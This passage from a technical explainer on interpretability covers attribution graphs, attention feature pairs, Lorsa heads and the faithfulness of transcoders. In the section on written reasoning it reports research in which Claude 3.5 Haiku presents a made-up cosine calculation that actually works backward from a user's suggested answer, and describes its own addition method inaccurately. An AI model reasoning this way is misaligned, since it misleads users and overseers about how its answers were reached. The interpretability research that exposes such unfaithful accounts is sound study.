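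It therefore makes sense to choose a few tokens that determine the content or direction of the text, such as a name, a number or the first word of a refusal. A second graph is worthwhile for an earlier word that may prepare for one of these tokens, as with "like" and "rabbit".

### Graphs whose nodes are tokens

For long outputs, Walker and Ewetz propose a graph that takes less compute, with only the tokens of the prompt and the answer as nodes. For every generated token, an existing attribution method scores how much each earlier token contributed. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so the shares coming into each generated token add up to 1.

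It then passes contributions back through earlier generated tokens. In the Lyon text, suppose "Paris" gets 0.7 of its score from "Lyon" and 0.3 from "capital", and the final "France" gets 0.8 from "Paris" and 0.1 each from "Lyon" and "capital". The two prompt tokens contribute equally to "France" directly, but adding the route through "Paris" gives "Lyon" a total of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 and "capital" a total of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. Circuit-tracer computes influence with the same sum over paths, but between features instead of tokens.

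Walker and Ewetz tested the method on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scoring whole sentences rather than single tokens. In one test, they deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original answer became less probable. CAGE did better than direct contributions alone in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. The comparisons clearly favor CAGE, though they are far from independent because they share models, examples and closely related measures.

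In another test, the researchers added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and checked how many of the relevant ones received roughly equal shares of the attribution. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons and improved the score by 40% on average, but its scores ranged from only 0.15 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The test also assumes that the model *should* use all the relevant sentences about equally, which may not be how it reached its answer.

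Without features, such a graph can show that "Paris" contributed to "France" but not what information it contributed. Dropping negative scores also hides anything that made a token less likely. When a generated sentence contains several facts, the calculation does not separate them. If a model writes "There are 12 apples and 3 boxes" and the next step uses only the 3, the method still passes credit back to the prompt sentences about apples. Walker and Ewetz describe the method as an abstraction for tracing influence through the text rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

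### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These steps are ordinary tokens, so an analyst can make a graph for a number in the middle of a calculation and see which earlier tokens and features contributed to it.

Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku on a problem where the model had to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In the graph for that number, the main inputs were features for the 4 in the user's hint and the 5 in the next multiplication. Haiku had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing these features moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On a similar problem with the square root of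 64, which Haiku can calculate, it wrote 8 whatever the hint was.

The graph helped to expose a false account here, but confirming an honest one is harder, because contributions from a written reason show that the model used those tokens, not that the reason is why it gave that answer. If the analyst had made a graph only for the final answer, 4, it might well have shown strong contributions from the written 0.8 and from the multiplication by 5. That would look like ordinary arithmetic, even though the values of both the step and the answer came from the hint.

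The analyst can test this by changing the text. If replacing the written step with a wrong one leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably didn't need that step. If the step changes whenever the hint does, the hint is at least part of its cause. The graph for the token 0.8 still doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the hint, because the method holds the attention pattern fixed.

An explanation written after an answer can't have caused that answer, so it needs separate treatment. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95 for 36 + 59, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1. But the graph for 95 in the same conversation contained the separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size.

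These examples come from one large model, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they might find. Hanna and Ameisen say that Qwen3 models of up to 14B parameters struggle with tasks complex enough to study this kind of unfaithful reasoning. Other researchers have trained classifiers on graphs of reasoning steps in open models (covered in a later section), but detecting a wrong step doesn't show whether the model's written reason was the real one.

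## What the graph leaves out about attention

An attribution graph shows what an attention head copied, but not why the head attended to that position. The graph holds attention weights fixed, so it leaves out the QK circuit that computes them. In the Lyon graph, lowering the attention weight from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the edge from "France" to "say Paris" from 3.0 to 0.6, but the graph would not show what caused the change.

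A feature can therefore be essential to an answer without having any outgoing edges. Suppose a feature at the last position gets its input from the word "country" and only makes the head attend to place names. Without this feature, the attention weight might fall to 0.1 and the model might no longer answer "Paris". But influence is calculated only along edges, so the feature's calculated influence on the output would be zero, and pruning would remove it.

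Ameisen and colleagues deliberately froze attention to separate what the model does given its attention patterns from why it has those patterns. For their case studies, they chose prompts where the patterns weren't the main thing to explain, but they also found many prompts for which the graphs were "essentially useless". Using neurons instead of transcoder features doesn't solve this problem, since the tracing method in *ADAG* also stops gradients from passing through queries and keys.

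### Two graphs that miss the main step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. The graph shows that the model copied the name from the prompt, but not why the model copied "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

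Earlier research on much smaller models had already found a likely answer in induction heads, which attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" came after the earlier "Aunt". The head makes this match in its QK circuit, so the graph doesn't show it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be seen as a regression in this case.

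Their other example is the multiple-choice question "In what year did World War II end?", with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the tokens following "(B)", and to the letter itself. It doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. If 1945 had been option C, the graph would probably have looked much the same, but with a different letter.

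The researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They suspected that attention heads use these features to find the right option, but they couldn't check this from the graph.

### Noticing the problem in a graph

The clearest warning sign is that the answer already appears in the prompt and the strongest paths run straight from that word to the same word in the output. The model may really be copying the word, but the graph doesn't explain why it copied that word rather than another.

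Another sign is a word that should matter but has little influence in the graph. In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" had minimal influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

The completeness and replacement scores can't detect the problem, because they measure only how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes. With perfect transcoders, the "Sally" graph would score 1.0 on both and still leave out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

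A simple test is to change one word and make a graph for each version. The invented prompt "We visited Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob. Later I phoned Aunt" should continue with "Sally". Changing the last word to "Uncle" should change the answer to "Bob". If the last word has little influence in either graph even though it decides the answer, it probably acts through attention.

Interventions can also detect the problem, but only if attention is allowed to change. Under constrained patching, which freezes attention, suppressing the "look for a place" feature would have no effect. Comparing the results of the same intervention with and without frozen attention gives a rough estimate of how much of a feature's effect passes through attention.

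### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain the patterns. Before the softmax, a head has a score for each pair of positions. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score for position $i$ attending to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

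The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either vector when the other stays the same. The researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to write each residual stream vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_u \sum_w a_u\, a_w \left(v_u^\top W_{QK}\, v_w\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $u$ indexes the features at position $i$ (the query side) and $w$ those at position $j$ (the key side). For each feature, $a$ is its activation and $v$ is its SAE decoder vector. Each term corresponds to a pair of features and is zero if either is inactive.

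In the Lyon example, the pair might be "look for a place" at the last position and "city" at "Lyon". At a weight of 0.5, "Lyon" gets as much attention as all other positions combined, and at 0.1 it gets a ninth as much. If the other scores stay the same, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 means lowering the score for "Lyon" by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. A pair that contributes 2.2 to that score would therefore account for the whole difference between an edge of 3.0 and one of 0.6.

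With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 such pairs of positions, so a layer with 16 heads would have about 34 million terms. An analyst can look at the largest terms for one head and two positions, but first has to know which head to look at.

Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which show how much each head contributed to an edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge may cover many layers and combine billions of paths through different heads. They avoid the problem by putting SAE features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. The loading of head $h$ on an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

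$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \alpha^h$$

where $O_hV_h$ is the head's OV circuit and $\alpha^h$ is its attention weight between the two positions. Loadings are proportional to attention weights, so a head that barely attends to the source will usually have a small loading.

However, the graph no longer has transcoders to bridge the MLPs, so edges through an MLP are gradients of a nonlinear function. These gradients may be hard to interpret or be accurate only very close to the original input. The researchers also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

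These calculations are more complicated for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, because their rotary position embeddings make the effective $W_{QK}$ depend on the distance between the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues say their method can be extended to all common types of attention. Gemma Scope includes residual stream SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, so an analyst could do the calculations on that model, but would have to write code for the position embeddings.

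### What the pairs showed in Haiku

In the "Sally" example, a small set of heads carried the name to the second "Aunt". These heads combined two rules of thumb, attending to any name and attending to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of these heads made the model stop copying "Sally" and predict common names for aunts instead. This intervention changed the features only inside the heads' QK circuits, so it is fairly direct evidence that the features affect where the heads attend.

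The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns, probably because later heads otherwise start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. So changing only the head with the highest loading could have little effect even if the explanation is right.

Other heads had already moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Here, "first name" features on the query side matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. So even this step depends on what the tokens mean, though it might look like simply attending to the previous token. The researchers left out the effect of position, which matters if a text mentions several aunts.

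Several feature matches can also contribute to the same attention score. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features matched "token after 'Mary'" features, and separately, aunt and uncle features matched each other. An explanation that includes only the pair with the largest contribution may leave out much of what produced the score.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and this tendency became stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. This attention pattern explains how the model gets from identifying the right option to writing its letter. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question about it, but error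 nodes hid how information passed between the two, so how the model identified 1945 as correct remains partly unexplained.

Which heads carry information can matter more than what they copy. In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer get strong input from fairly similar features at "banana", but one set of heads carries that input when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention of the heads for matching statements and lowers the attention of the heads for mismatches, while "banana" and "red" has the opposite effect.

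On the yellow prompt, boosting one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature on the query side changed the answer to "No", even at moderate strength. The same heads also seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the statement. An ordinary graph would show the input from "banana" but not the comparison with the colour, so a reader could easily infer the wrong mechanism.

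These results are more convincing than the original graphs for the same prompts, but they all come from one large model and a few hand-picked examples. We would need to intervene on a small model to learn whether its heads match similar pairs.

### Reducing the number of pairs

A long list of feature pairs may represent only a few real comparisons. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a small number of directions in which queries and keys must align to produce a high score. Kamath and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers trained SAEs together with a mask, rewarding the use of as few feature pairs as possible.

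*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) replaces lists of example texts with explicit rules for when an attention feature is active. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further to make its attention much sparser. This should leave fewer connections to explain, but the analyst has to show that the retrained model still works like the original.

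### Replacing attention with sparse heads

Another approach treats attention layers the way transcoders treat MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lorsa, a module that approximates an attention layer with thousands of simple heads. Lorsa is designed for cases where one attention head performs several functions or several heads share one function.

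Each Lorsa head reads a single direction $w_v$ from the residual stream and writes a single direction $w_o$:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output at } i = z_i\, w_o$$

The number $z_i$ serves as a feature activation. At each position, only the heads with the largest values produce output. Each term in the sum shows how much one earlier token contributed to the activation.

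For Llama 3.1 8B, the team replaced the 32 attention heads in each layer with about 32,000 Lorsa heads, of which 128 are active per token. Lorsa heads need many dimensions to compute their attention patterns well, which takes a lot of memory, so each group of 128 heads shares one set of query and key weights. Even so, each Lorsa layer has 512 million parameters, eight times as many as the original attention layer.

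Some of these heads are easy to understand. For "36+62=", six of them bring the two numbers to the last position, three for each number. For 36, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. The addition graphs for Haiku complement this by showing how the model then combines the numbers.

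On Pythia-160M, a language model explained Lorsa heads about as well as it explained the features of SAEs trained on attention outputs. Lorsa did better in 6 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in 15. The team also found known types of head, including induction heads. In the version published in 2026, He and colleagues also reported induction heads that work on characters rather than whole tokens, and clear circuits in a toy transformer whose computation they had tried to make fully sparse.

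Most Lorsa heads were inactive, which wastes much of the added computation. In early attempts, the team also failed to find Lorsa heads that interact through queries or keys. The "Sally" example needs this kind of interaction, because one head has to mark "Sally" as the word after "Aunt" before another can find it.

A more basic problem is that Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. It is trained only to reproduce the attention layer's output, so a Lorsa head could produce the right output by attending to a token for a different reason than the original model does. Even a perfect explanation of the Lorsa head's attention would then be wrong about the original model.

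A multitoken transcoder, an alternative described on Anthropic's interpretability site, Transformer Circuits Thread, avoids this by reusing the original heads' attention patterns. Each feature has a fixed mixture of these patterns. But the transcoder takes the patterns as given, so explaining them requires an additional method such as QK attribution.

### Attention nodes on Neuronpedia

Lorsa is the easiest of these methods to try on a small open model. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that contain both transcoder features and Lorsa heads. The heads appear as triangles. Clicking one shows the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention, and the query-side and key-side features that contributed most overall.

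For the "Sally" prompt, a user could start at the logit, look for a triangle that carries the name to the last position and check whether its main pairs involve "Aunt". If they involve only general features for names, either the model uses a cruder rule than Haiku does or Lorsa has missed the match. Running the original model with "Aunt" changed to "Uncle" in the prompt would help to decide between the two.

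The additional nodes make graphs larger. Neuronpedia labels the Lorsa set "16k" and "k64", which presumably means about 16,000 heads per layer with 64 active at a time. Over 28 layers, that would give 1,792 attention nodes per token before pruning. Each has its own list of feature pairs, so a full explanation requires much more reading than an ordinary graph does.

Lorsa also adds its own reconstruction errors to those of the transcoders. The announcement gives no figures for these errors or for how accurately the combined replacement predicts the next token. Kamath and colleagues had trouble with error nodes, which is a reason to check Lorsa's errors first. For Qwen3-1.7B, a sensible approach is to form a hypothesis from the attention nodes and then test it on the original attention heads.

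### One head, many jobs

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built an interactive tool that shows what a head does across a large collection of texts. They found that this rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, so an analyst who knows which head matters may still mislabel it by naming it after its role in the graph.

One attention head in Haiku seemed to measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. But it also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. Among years, it responds strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986, so even this description is inexact.

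"Finds the correct answer" would be a fair label for the multiple-choice head in one graph, but it describes the head poorly overall. None of the texts on which the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It also helps to classify sentiment and follow dialogue, apparently by finding content that an earlier part of the model has marked as relevant. The researchers' best guess is that this is all one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced.

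The token a head attends to can be misleading, because the head may be using information that an earlier head wrote at that position. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at the "a", and the later head was comparing the two countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. An analyst should therefore check the features at a position before concluding that a head is attending to the word itself.

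Lorsa has one output direction per feature. Luger and colleagues point out that methods of this kind have to split a general behaviour, such as copying any repeated word, into many pieces. The Lorsa heads listed by He and colleagues include separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian. He and colleagues regard these as finer-grained versions of known heads, but an analyst who wants to explain copying in general would have to recombine them.

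The two teams also differ on how often several heads share one behaviour. He and colleagues found that about 25% of their Lorsa units were spread over more than one original head. Luger and colleagues suspect that such sharing happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The Lorsa result suggests sharing, but it could partly reflect how Lorsa divides up the layer's output.

A public HeadVis demonstration covers every head in Gemma 3 1B, for which transcoders are also available. The open-source version doesn't let users enter their own text or rank heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. A reader of a graph would therefore have to find the relevant heads by other means, then use HeadVis to check how those heads behave on other texts.

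### Competition between positions

These explanations concern the score for one pair of positions, but the softmax makes every attention weight depend on the scores of other positions too. Suppose the Lyon prompt also mentioned Madrid. If "Madrid" had a higher score, the weight on "Lyon" could fall from 0.5 to 0.1 while the score for "Lyon" stayed the same. The feature pairs for "Lyon" would be unchanged, and the edge would be weaker because of a position that might not appear in the pruned graph.

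Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs for every position, including those that lower a score, but they have no automatic way to find the important competitors. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" simply by giving A a higher score. They don't know how common such rules are. On a short prompt, the user can look for one by removing the word the head attends to most and checking where it attends instead.

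## Whether the graph describes the model or its replacement

Because of its error nodes, the local replacement model would match the original model's output on the prompt even if its transcoders had random weights. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models work the same way.

Even a transcoder with no error on a prompt can misrepresent how the MLP works. Suppose an MLP doubles a number and its transcoder adds 3 to it. If the number is 3, both give 6 and the error is zero. But if an intervention raises the number to 4, the MLP gives 8 and the transcoder gives 7.

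The same thing can happen with real per-layer transcoders. Let $M$ be the MLP, $T$ its transcoder and $x_0$ the MLP's input on the prompt. The local replacement model treats the error as a constant, so for any other input $x$ it computes

$$\hat{M}(x) = T(x) + \big(M(x_0) - T(x_0)\big)$$

At $x_0$, the replacement's output equals the MLP's output $M(x_0)$ for any $T$. After a small change $\delta$ in the input, the MLP's output changes by about $J_M\,\delta$ and the replacement's by about $J_T\,\delta$, where $J_M$ and $J_T$ are the Jacobians of $M$ and $T$ at $x_0$. The two respond alike only if these Jacobians agree, but transcoder training compares only the outputs.

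Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which the model and its replacement respond alike. They point out that even a CLT with zero error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's and so fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that varied training data and the need to match the MLP output at every layer make this less likely, but can't guarantee it.

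### How both models respond to the same change

"Circuit Tracing" tests faithfulness directly on an 18-layer research model by disturbing the residual stream at one token position. The test adds a feature's encoder vector, adds a random direction or changes an earlier feature. It makes the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention patterns frozen in both. At each later layer, it subtracts the activations of the undisturbed run to get the net effect of the change, then compares the effects in the two models.

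One layer later, the replacement's effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true effects and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is a fraction of the squared size of the true effect, a cosine of 0.8 means it must be at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The measured error is close to that minimum, so at this distance the replacement gets the size of the effect about right and misses mainly in direction.

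Agreement between the replacement and the model gets worse with every further layer. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can be far off. The CLTs with the most features were slightly less faithful in direction than smaller ones and had larger errors in size, even though they reproduced the MLP outputs better. A low reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes much of the error in size. If a disturbance doubles the residual stream, the original model doubles its divisor too, and the next block receives the same vector as before. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor and passes on a vector twice as large, and this can repeat at every layer. The explanation is more convincing for size than for direction, because a new divisor mainly changes the length of the vector the next block receives.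 Freezing the normalization in the original model as well would show how much of the error it causes. In the eight-layer toy transcoder from the blog post *One Nonlinearity Left*, doing so improved the predicted directions only slightly.

Many other interventions did come out as the graphs predicted, but most of them were much less demanding tests, because they checked only the direction of an effect, often at the layer where it was largest. A graph can pass such a test even if the effect sizes it predicts are far off. The successful interventions therefore support claims such as "the Texas features promote Austin", but not the exact numbers on the edges.

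The comparison also makes the graph look more accurate than it would in ordinary use. Attention was held fixed in both models, whereas in a normal run it can respond to the change. The local replacement model could also activate features that were inactive on the prompt. An analyst who multiplies edges along a path can't account for these features, so their predictions will usually be worse than the replacement model's.

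### What error nodes hide

Error nodes at least show where the replacement fails to match the model. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and random capitals, for an Office macro that searches for passwords. The graph has features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so readers cannot trace what led to the refusal.

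Haiku evidently recognized enough of the request to refuse it, but the CLT couldn't represent how it did so. This isn't surprising, since the prompt looks very different from the texts the CLT was likely to handle well. Users of small models can expect similar trouble with heavy misspelling, rare languages or unusual formatting, and should check the error nodes on those tokens before interpreting the rest of the graph.

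The overall error also tends to be larger in more capable models. Anthropic's largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku, a CLT with three times as many features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token. Even a moderate error can contain something essential. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a verb circuit stopped working when its error nodes were removed.

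Error nodes don't cover mistakes in the feature labels. Ameisen and colleagues say their descriptions of features are usually much too coarse to account for exactly when the features are active. A graph with hardly any error nodes can therefore still be misleading once someone has labeled its features.

### Features that are off

An ordinary graph contains only active features, but sometimes the model's answer depends on a feature being off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active when it is asked about something unfamiliar. Features for known people and for questions with known answers suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them.

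The invented numbers below show how this works for one such feature with a threshold of 0:

| Input to "can't answer" | "Michael Jordan" | "Michael Batkin" |
|---|---|---|
| From features for the question | 3 | 3 |
| From features for a known name | −4 | 0 |
| Pre-activation | −1 | 3 |
| Has a node in the graph | no | yes |

The edge of −4 determines whether the model answers, but the Jordan graph cannot show it. The same omission affects any attempt to explain why a model made something up, because the analyst needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features off.

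Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about real people with prompts about invented ones, such as Michael Batkin, and examining features active on at least one prompt of each pair. They could then add the inactive features to the graph by hand. A circuit-tracer user can start the same way by calling `get_activations` on both prompts and looking for features whose activations differ greatly at the last position, where it matters least if the two names split into tokens differently.

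This works only if the analyst can think of a suitable contrast. An invented name is an obvious choice for a prompt about a person, but the right contrast for an ordinary sentence from a novel is much less clear. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on. In the example, removing the "known name" features would switch on "can't answer". The search would need many runs, though, and could still miss a feature that two separate inputs suppress, because removing only one would leave it off.

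### When the transcoder invents a mechanism

A more worrying possibility is that the features in the graph are active and well labelled, and reproduce the MLP's output accurately, but compute it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example of this. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, but the true mechanism in his example is known exactly.

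The original network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random data learned almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one data point, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and a 0 everywhere else, so that it made up 5% of the training set. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detected this particular point and produced all three outputs at once. The features for the three individual inputs shifted so that they were no longer active on that point.

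The original network treats the repeated point like any other. The transcoder memorized it because memorization needs only one active feature on that point, while the correct mechanism needs three and so incurs a larger sparsity penalty. Olah found that the strength of this effect depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the pressure for sparsity.

A graph made with this transcoder would give the right outputs but show the wrong dependencies. The first output would depend on all three inputs, because they jointly activate the memorized feature, whereas in the network it depends only on the first input.

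Training text is full of repeated passages, such as licences, legal notices and famous quotations. Language models probably memorize some of them, so a feature that responds to one exact passage may be faithful to the model. The graph alone doesn't show whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

Olah's proposed remedy follows from the slopes in the first equation. During training, he adds a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians,

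$$\|J_M - J_T\|_F^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_M v - J_T v\|^2$$

where $v$ is a random vector. Calculating the full Jacobians would be extremely expensive, but a few random vectors give a cheap estimate. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the memorized feature, although the features for the three inputs remained slightly off.

It is harder to say how well Jacobian matching would work on a language model. A transcoder could reduce the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also thinks a perfect match would be undesirable if the model is in superposition. A feature spread over ten neurons would give the Jacobian one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons represent. Matching the small components would add clutter to the transcoder without explaining the feature.

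A per-layer transcoder is also limited in how far it can depart from the model's own computation, because it has to reproduce the true MLP output after every layer. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because a feature that reads at layer 1 can directly produce part of the output of layer 10.

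### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

This freedom may explain the Copenhagen example, where the CLT graph left out the Denmark steps that appear in the PLT graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that such omissions are a predictable result of CLT training. A LessWrong post of the same title describes the experiments, most of which come from a one-week research sprint.

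The researchers set the weights of a small two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer checks the two pairs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

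If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and likewise for c and d. The four values add up to 2, which makes i equal to 1, only when both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using a second-layer feature. It learned a lookup table of eight features in the first layer. Four detected the four combinations for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four detected that one of the pairs didn't differ. A PLT trained on the same network did learn the second step. Cutting the connection between the layers in the real network destroys the answer, but the CLT's description of the network contains no such connection.

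The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. It depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. Once a feature is active in an early layer, letting it write to later layers as well therefore adds less to the penalty than using separate features there.

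#### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

The researchers found signs of the same tendency in real models. In a CLT they trained for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while comparably trained PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared graphs made with one of the CLTs from Hanna's team to graphs made with the Gemma Scope PLTs. Nearly all positive contributions in the CLT graphs came from features in layers 0 and 1, while those in the PLT graphs were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

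We would expect this pattern if CLTs skip steps, but it doesn't prove that they do. If several layers merely strengthen the same feature, a faithful CLT should also represent it once, in an early layer, and write to all the others from there.

The most interesting evidence comes from a single prompt. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT licence, a standard free-software text, and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The PLT graph has features that promote forms of "sell" and others that are active in lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists, and were not active on any of 20 control prompts. When the researchers set the verb features to −0.7 times their original value, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on an invented licence.

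The CLT graph had no apparent counterpart to these verb features. Its important features connected mostly to features in the first two layers that either identified single tokens or were always active. The PLT graph therefore suggests that the model uses general grammar plus some memory of the licence, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorization.

The steering experiment suggests that the CLT account is incomplete, since changing the verb features had a sensible effect on text the model couldn't have memorized. But it doesn't show that the rest of the PLT graph is right. The researchers concede that the model might use a simple lookup and that the steps in between might be artifacts of the PLTs. The licence is also repeated often, which, given Olah's toy model, is another reason to be cautious about anything in either graph that looks like memorization.

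#### What readers objected to

One reader of the post said that the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers liked the idea but argued that two different mechanisms can produce the same output on every input, just as there are several correct ways to multiply. Anyone who uses a graph to learn which steps a model took needs the replacement to match the model's mechanism as well as its outputs.

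The researchers' preferred fix is to make the penalty count each decoder separately, so that four decoders would be penalized about as much as four features. A reader who tried this on Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers. The researchers also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers, but they haven't tested this.

Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation test doesn't show a clear advantage for PLTs either. PLTs were about as faithful as CLTs in the direction of the resulting changes. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but then grew slightly faster in the largest sets. However, changing an early feature is a poor way to detect a skipped step. In the XOR network, changing an input from 1 to −1 gives the correct new answer in both the network and the CLT. Exposing the shortcut requires changing the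 step that the CLT leaves out. For the Copenhagen prompt, that would mean suppressing the PLTs' Denmark features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes.

### Whether another dictionary gives the same graph

The features learned by a transcoder or autoencoder are often called its dictionary. The licence example shows that two dictionaries for the same model can suggest different mechanisms. Even dictionaries of the same type can have very different features. For GPT-2 Small, Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a CLT with 49,152 features per layer and a ReLU, while the team that studied the MIT licence trained one with about 10,000 per layer and a JumpReLU. Both CLTs were trained on 100 million tokens, but from different collections of text. The larger CLT may well split a concept among several features where the smaller one has a single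 feature.

We therefore shouldn't expect two graphs to match feature by feature. It is fairer to compare groups of features and the paths between them. This comparison supports the Texas step, because features for the state appear in Gemma-2-2B with both PLTs and CLTs, and changing them redirects the answer. It doesn't support the explanation of the licence, but an analyst who had made only one of the two graphs would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

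Agreement between dictionaries is reassuring only if they would disagree when there was nothing meaningful to find. One way to test this is to train dictionaries on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Such experiments with sparse autoencoders found that the usual summary scores often can't show whether features reflect anything the model has learned. This may be because text itself has structure that sparse features can pick up and random layers largely preserve.

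The random-weights result isn't a reason to dismiss all features, since some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. But a good average score for how well a language model can describe the features is weak evidence for a graph made from them. The result also concerns autoencoders, whereas a transcoder has the harder task of predicting an output from an input.

### Using the model's own neurons

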